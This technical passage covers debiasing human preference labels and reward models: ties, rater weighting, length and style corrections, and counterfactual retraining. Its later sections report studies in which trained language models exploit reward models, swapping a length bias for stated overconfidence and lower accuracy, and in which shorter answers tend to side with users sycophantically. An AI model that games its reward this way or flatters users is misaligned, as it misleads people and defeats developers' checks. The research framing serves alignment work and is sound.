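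Randomly assigning pairs to raters and shifts keeps a night shift's habits, for example, from being concentrated in the medical prompts. It spreads the habits across the dataset but doesn't remove them. An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar that mixed raters' goals and prompt types supports random assignment. Vendors lose some flexibility because they can't send cancer questions to whoever is free, but they can randomise among the raters who are qualified to judge them.

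A "no preference" option spares raters from inventing a choice between two equally good greetings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a public ranking of chatbots, offers users four options: left, right, both good and both bad. The ranking counts a tie as half a win for each side. A reward model can learn from ties in the same way, with p as its probability that A wins:

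penalty for a tie = −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

The training loss on a tie is smallest when the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, so a tie teaches the model to score the two answers equally. A developer who discards ties loses that information. However, raters may use the tie option to avoid reading the answers. An auditor should worry if ties become more common late in a session, or if raters declare ties when one answer contains a planted error. Scale AI also lets users decline a comparison, but only before they see either answer, so nobody can skip a pair because the answers are long. An experiment would be needed to show that a tie option produces a better reward model.

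The case for session limits is the weakest. Limits should keep tired raters from labelling, but they require hiring more people or giving each rater less paid work. It is still unclear whether fatigue biases preference raters, so a vendor should base any limit on an experiment with its own raters.

Developers can also control which pairs raters see. If a language model writes eight answers and the software picks two whose lengths differ by less than 10%, raters can hardly choose by length. This requires generating more text. Raters also never indicate whether a longer answer is worth the extra reading, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores answers whose lengths differ more.

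Another approach is to balance the finished dataset so that the longer answer wins half the time. This discards some labels where the longer answer was better, and it may not be enough. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on Skywork data that, according to the paper, contained no explicit preference for length. The model's scores still correlated with length (0.53) on a separate test. Longer answers in that test may have been better, but the result is a good reason to test the reward model as well as the labels.

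Collecting a second, independent judgment on each pair helps detect random errors. Suppose each rater errs at random on 20% of pairs. Two raters then agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Sending only the disputed pairs to a third rater gives the right label for 90% of all pairs, at an average of 2.3 labels per pair. The same money would buy single labels on more than twice as many pairs. If both raters favour long answers, however, the second will tend to repeat the first rater's errors.

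### When one option means more work

The second rater should not see the first rater's choice, because checking a suggestion is a different task from judging afresh. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how 2,784 online workers checked suggestions they believed came from an AI. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in some. They randomly assigned some workers to also type the correct value whenever they flagged an error.

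Requiring workers to supply a correction made them more likely to accept the suggested figure, but it didn't make them less accurate overall. They accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

The same thing could happen with preference labels. A form that asks for a written reason only when a rater declares a tie will probably collect too few ties, and one that asks only when a rater states a preference will probably collect too many. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge and another make the corrections. For preference labels, it may be enough to ask for the same amount of work whichever option a rater picks.

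A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect, so paying for accuracy may not fix a badly designed form. Workers noticed 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the task's definitions. A second look may therefore catch slips much better than misunderstandings. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't measure how much the suggestions influenced people.

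### Position and rater terms

After collection, an analyst can add what the Bradley–Terry formula leaves out:

log-odds of choosing A = a × [r(A) − r(B)] + b × s

Here s is +1 if A was shown first and −1 if it was shown second, and b is the strength of the position habit. The slope a measures how closely a rater's choices follow the scores, and is 0 for someone who clicks at random. Both a and b can differ between raters. The analyst estimates the scores, a and b jointly, then keeps only the scores.

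In the earlier example, raters chose A 81.8% of the time when it came first (log-odds 1.5) and 62.2% when it came second (log-odds 0.5). The average of the two log-odds, 1 point, is A's lead, and half their difference, 0.5, is the position bias. If A always came first, the analyst would see only the 1.5 and could not separate A's lead from the position bias.

The formula assumes that position adds the same amount to every pair. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tested this with an AI judge that compared items on several features. The position effect differed significantly between features, but allowing for these differences changed the typical score by only 1% of the spread in scores. The assumption can be wrong without much harm if the design keeps position effects out of the scores.

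Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses terms of this kind. In May 2026 it began to count votes from a new format, in which two models compete in the middle of an ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these voters favoured the left-hand model and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) gave each of its expert annotators a separate offset and slope when it ranked five possible answers to questions about mental healthcare. The answer the question's author preferred was always among the top three with these terms, but sometimes came last without them. The paper acknowledges that this measure is not ideal, since the question's author could be wrong.

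### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining the judgments of several people when nobody knows the right answers. A simple version for preference labels works like this:

1. Treat the majority's choice on each pair as the right one.
2. Calculate each rater's accuracy q, the share of pairs on which the rater matches those choices.
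3. Count the votes again, giving each rater a weight of log(q / (1 − q)).
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If one of the more accurate raters chooses A and two of the less accurate raters choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81 despite having fewer votes, and has an 80% probability of being the right choice.

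Crowd-BT builds the same idea into the Bradley–Terry model. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, it adds a parameter for the probability that a rater agrees with the true preference. If p is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that A wins:

P(rater chooses A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Both methods assume that each pair has one right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose six of ten raters always pick the longer answer, while the other four read carefully, and the longer answer is better half of the time. The six are always in the majority, so their estimated accuracy is 100%. The careful raters match the majority on only half of the pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 50% and their labels, the only useful ones, get a weight of zero.

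### Style terms in public leaderboards

Leaderboards use a similar correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style features to the model that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. With length alone, the formula is:

log-odds of A winning = strength(A's model) − strength(B's model) + γ × (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

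Dividing by the total length makes a 20-word difference count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. Li and colleagues also counted headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. When they controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

In April 2025, Arena tried correcting for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, and the correction lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok-3. Scale AI also controlled for loading time, and found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. This fits Lambert's suspicion that fast replies can seem less intelligent, and fits less well with Termignon and colleagues' suspicion that they seem more fluent. But slower models may also have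 been better in ways Scale AI did not measure.

The correction assumes that length is unrelated to quality once the strength of the models is accounted for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, since a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The correction also assumes that style has the same effect everywhere. In August 2025, Arena stopped controlling for style in its ranking of search models because the effects differed from those in ordinary chat.

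Adding a separate length term isn't enough to remove length bias from a reward model. A leaderboard gives each chatbot a single strength rating that can't depend on the length of a particular answer, but a reward model reads the answer, so its score can favour longer answers even with the extra term. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a 2024 method that addresses this by training the reward model to produce one signal for quality and another for length. The developer discards the length signal before training the language model.

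### A length term that reverses two answers

The tenant whose landlord kept the deposit received a short answer, A, and B, which is three times as long. Suppose 57% of raters choose B. B's lead is then log(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28 points.

To find out how much of this is due to length, the developer shows the same raters other pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other, again three times as long. They choose the padded copy 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.41. The length ratio in the leaderboard formula is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so:

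γ = 0.41 / 0.5 ≈ 0.81

B's corrected lead = 0.28 − 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ −0.12

Answer A now scores higher. If the answers had been equally long, the corrected model would expect 47% of raters to choose B.

If raters had chosen the padded copies 55% of the time instead of 60%, B would have kept a lead of 0.08. With 400 labels on padded pairs, the 95% interval for a result of 60% is about 55% to 65%, so the developer could not be sure that the order should change.

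The choice of pairs used to estimate the length term matters even more. In ordinary data, longer answers also tend to contain more information. Suppose they win 65% of the time at this length ratio. A length term estimated from those pairs would take 0.62 points from B, including 0.21 points for useful information. The correction can also have the wrong sign. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges mostly rejected padding, and for raters like them the correction should raise the longer answer's score.

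### Losses that allow for flipped labels

If raters sometimes record the wrong choice, training can correct for it with the Crowd-BT formula, using the same chance of a flipped label, ε = 1 − q, for every rater. The formula's output replaces p, the model's predicted probability of the intended choice, in the usual log loss. With ε at 10%, a recorded share of 74% corresponds to an intended share of 80%, so the correction reverses the shrinkage toward 50% that the slips caused.

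The method assumes that the developer knows ε and that it is the same for every pair. If the real rate is 5%, an intended share of 80% appears as 77%. A developer who assumes 10% will infer 84% and give A an exaggerated lead of 1.64.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of unreliable rater. One sometimes labels at random, and so makes mistakes at some minimum rate even on obvious pairs. The other follows the scores less closely, like a rater with a low slope, but makes few mistakes when one answer is clearly better. Giving raters both easy and difficult pairs with known answers would show which description fits.

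This correction is rarely urgent, because random slips do limited harm, and it does nothing about raters who all lean the same way.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases they had found in the Skywork reward models. For each biasing feature, such as jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer stayed the same and still counted as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, added some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples for the structure and jargon features, and trained the reward models further on this data.

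Average miscalibration fell by 6.9 percentage points, from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and the judges' fell from 20.5 points to 10.0 (the paper reports a reduction of 10.6). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
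|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the scores before and after retraining as separate samples even though both come from the same test pairs. But with about 100 pairs per feature, the results for length, flattery and structure remain uncertain.

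The method assumes that the added feature makes an answer worse. This assumption was reasonable for jargon, which the judges had mostly rejected, but not for structure or flattery, which the reward models had favoured no more than the judges did. Retraining left the models about 10 points below the judges on structure and widened the small gap on flattery. A developer with a rule against flattery may want the wider gap, but the judges' votes can't justify it.

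The reward models may also have learned something other than what the new training pairs were meant to teach. GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing answer in each pair, so a model could reduce its penalty by marking down anything that sounded like GPT-4o's rewriting. The test partly guards against this because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions there. Test pairs written by people would be a stronger check.

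### Newer ways to remove length and style

Training on ties assumes only that a feature should make no difference. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred answer, change only an irrelevant feature, and add both versions to the training data, with each equally likely to be labelled the winner. Training then penalises a model for scoring the versions differently, which pushes the scores together. This works with DPO as well as with a separate reward model.

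Many of these ties are wasted, because a model that already scores both versions equally has nothing to learn from them. If m is the difference between the two scores, the strength of the push is proportional to:

tanh(m / 2)

A tie whose answers the model scores 2 points apart pushes those scores together about 15 times as hard as one whose answers it scores 0.1 apart. Moya and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the ties with the largest differences, which requires only that the model score each answer. In their experiments, their selection methods needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by about the same amount. The developer still has to decide which features are irrelevant, because two versions of an answer aren't really tied if the extra paragraph in one contains a useful warning.

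Other methods change the reward model itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.53 to 0.47, the lowest of the methods it compared, but most of the correlation remained. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a finished reward model while it scores answers, and covers five features of style, including length, exclamation marks and bold text.

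### When a correction removes quality

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can make it score short ones too highly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had carefully chosen the training data to remove a bias towards verbosity, and some of these models scored short, wrong answers above correct ones.

A good check of a length correction uses four versions of each answer: short and correct, padded and correct, short and wrong, and padded and wrong. After a successful correction, the two correct versions should score about the same, and both should score above the wrong ones. The auditor should add a fifth version that is longer because it includes a relevant fact. If its score falls along with the padded correct version's, the correction is removing credit for relevant information.

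The correlation between score and length is a poor substitute for this check. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published calibration method on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models preferred shorter answers after calibration, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias. An auditor should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each prompt.

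### When the unusual rater is right

Suppose a tenth of raters use wheelchairs and reject travel advice that leaves out step-free routes. They disagree with most other raters on travel prompts and agree with them on everything else. An algorithm that weights raters by accuracy will count the disagreements as errors and reduce these raters' influence on all subjects. A loss function that allows for flipped labels will treat their choices on travel prompts as labelling mistakes.

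An auditor can check where down-weighted raters disagree with the others. A careless rater will disagree on all kinds of prompts and will often choose differently when a pair is repeated. A rater with a principled objection will disagree mostly on one subject, do so consistently, and be able to explain why. The auditor can also refit the scores using only the down-weighted raters' labels, then read the pairs in which a different answer wins. If the differences reflect values, the developer has to decide openly whose values count, and may need separate scores for different users.

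Since September 2025, the public ranking Arena has removed votes from people with "statistically anomalous voting patterns" to filter out arbitrary votes. The changelog does not describe the test, so outsiders can't tell whether it also removes votes from thoughtful people with unusual tastes.

### When the trained model finds another shortcut

Even a correction that works as intended on the reward model can fail when a developer trains a language model with it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for length:

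corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Here λ is the strength of the length penalty, and a token is a word or part of a word. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
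| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only accuracy and answer length would have thought the length penalty had worked. The researchers expect this kind of substitution because a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models score the absence of hedging as confidence. They ran each setting four times, but with only one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

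Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule it out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward model, the correction and all the test results stay the same, and only the language model's starting point changes. Training improves the answers from one starting point, but from another it replaces the old bias with a new one or removes something valuable.

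They then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, according to either the original results or their re-test. Twelve reported better trained models but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the trained model. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining experiment also stopped at the reward model.

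*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction in mathematical training. The strength determined whether the trained model's answers became longer or shorter. A developer should therefore try several strengths and measure the trained model's answers each time.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Penalising length could therefore also encourage sycophancy, although they found no significant increase in sycophancy in their own training runs.

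### Comparing trained models on fresh human judgments

The final check is to train two language models from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and ask people which answers they prefer. A first test uses less compute because it skips the training. The starting model writes perhaps 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selects the answer it scores highest.

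The correction may also have shrunk the gaps between scores, which acts like a stronger KL penalty, so the corrected model might behave better only because training changed it less. The developer should compare the corrected and uncorrected models when they have moved about equally far from the initial model.

The judges should be people who did not supply the training labels, and they should see new prompts with the answers in random order. If 55% of people really prefer the corrected model, about 785 judgments on separate prompts give a four-in-five chance of detecting that preference. Ties reduce the number of useful judgments, so the developer should collect more.

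New judges can have the same biases as the original raters. If they prefer long answers and the corrected model writes shorter ones, that model may lose the comparison despite being better. A win would then be strong evidence for the correction, but a loss would be hard to interpret. Experts should therefore check the facts in a sample of answers, and some readers should try to use the advice.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two unrelated starting models. This roughly doubles the work, but they prove that a corrected reward model can improve one language model and make another worse.
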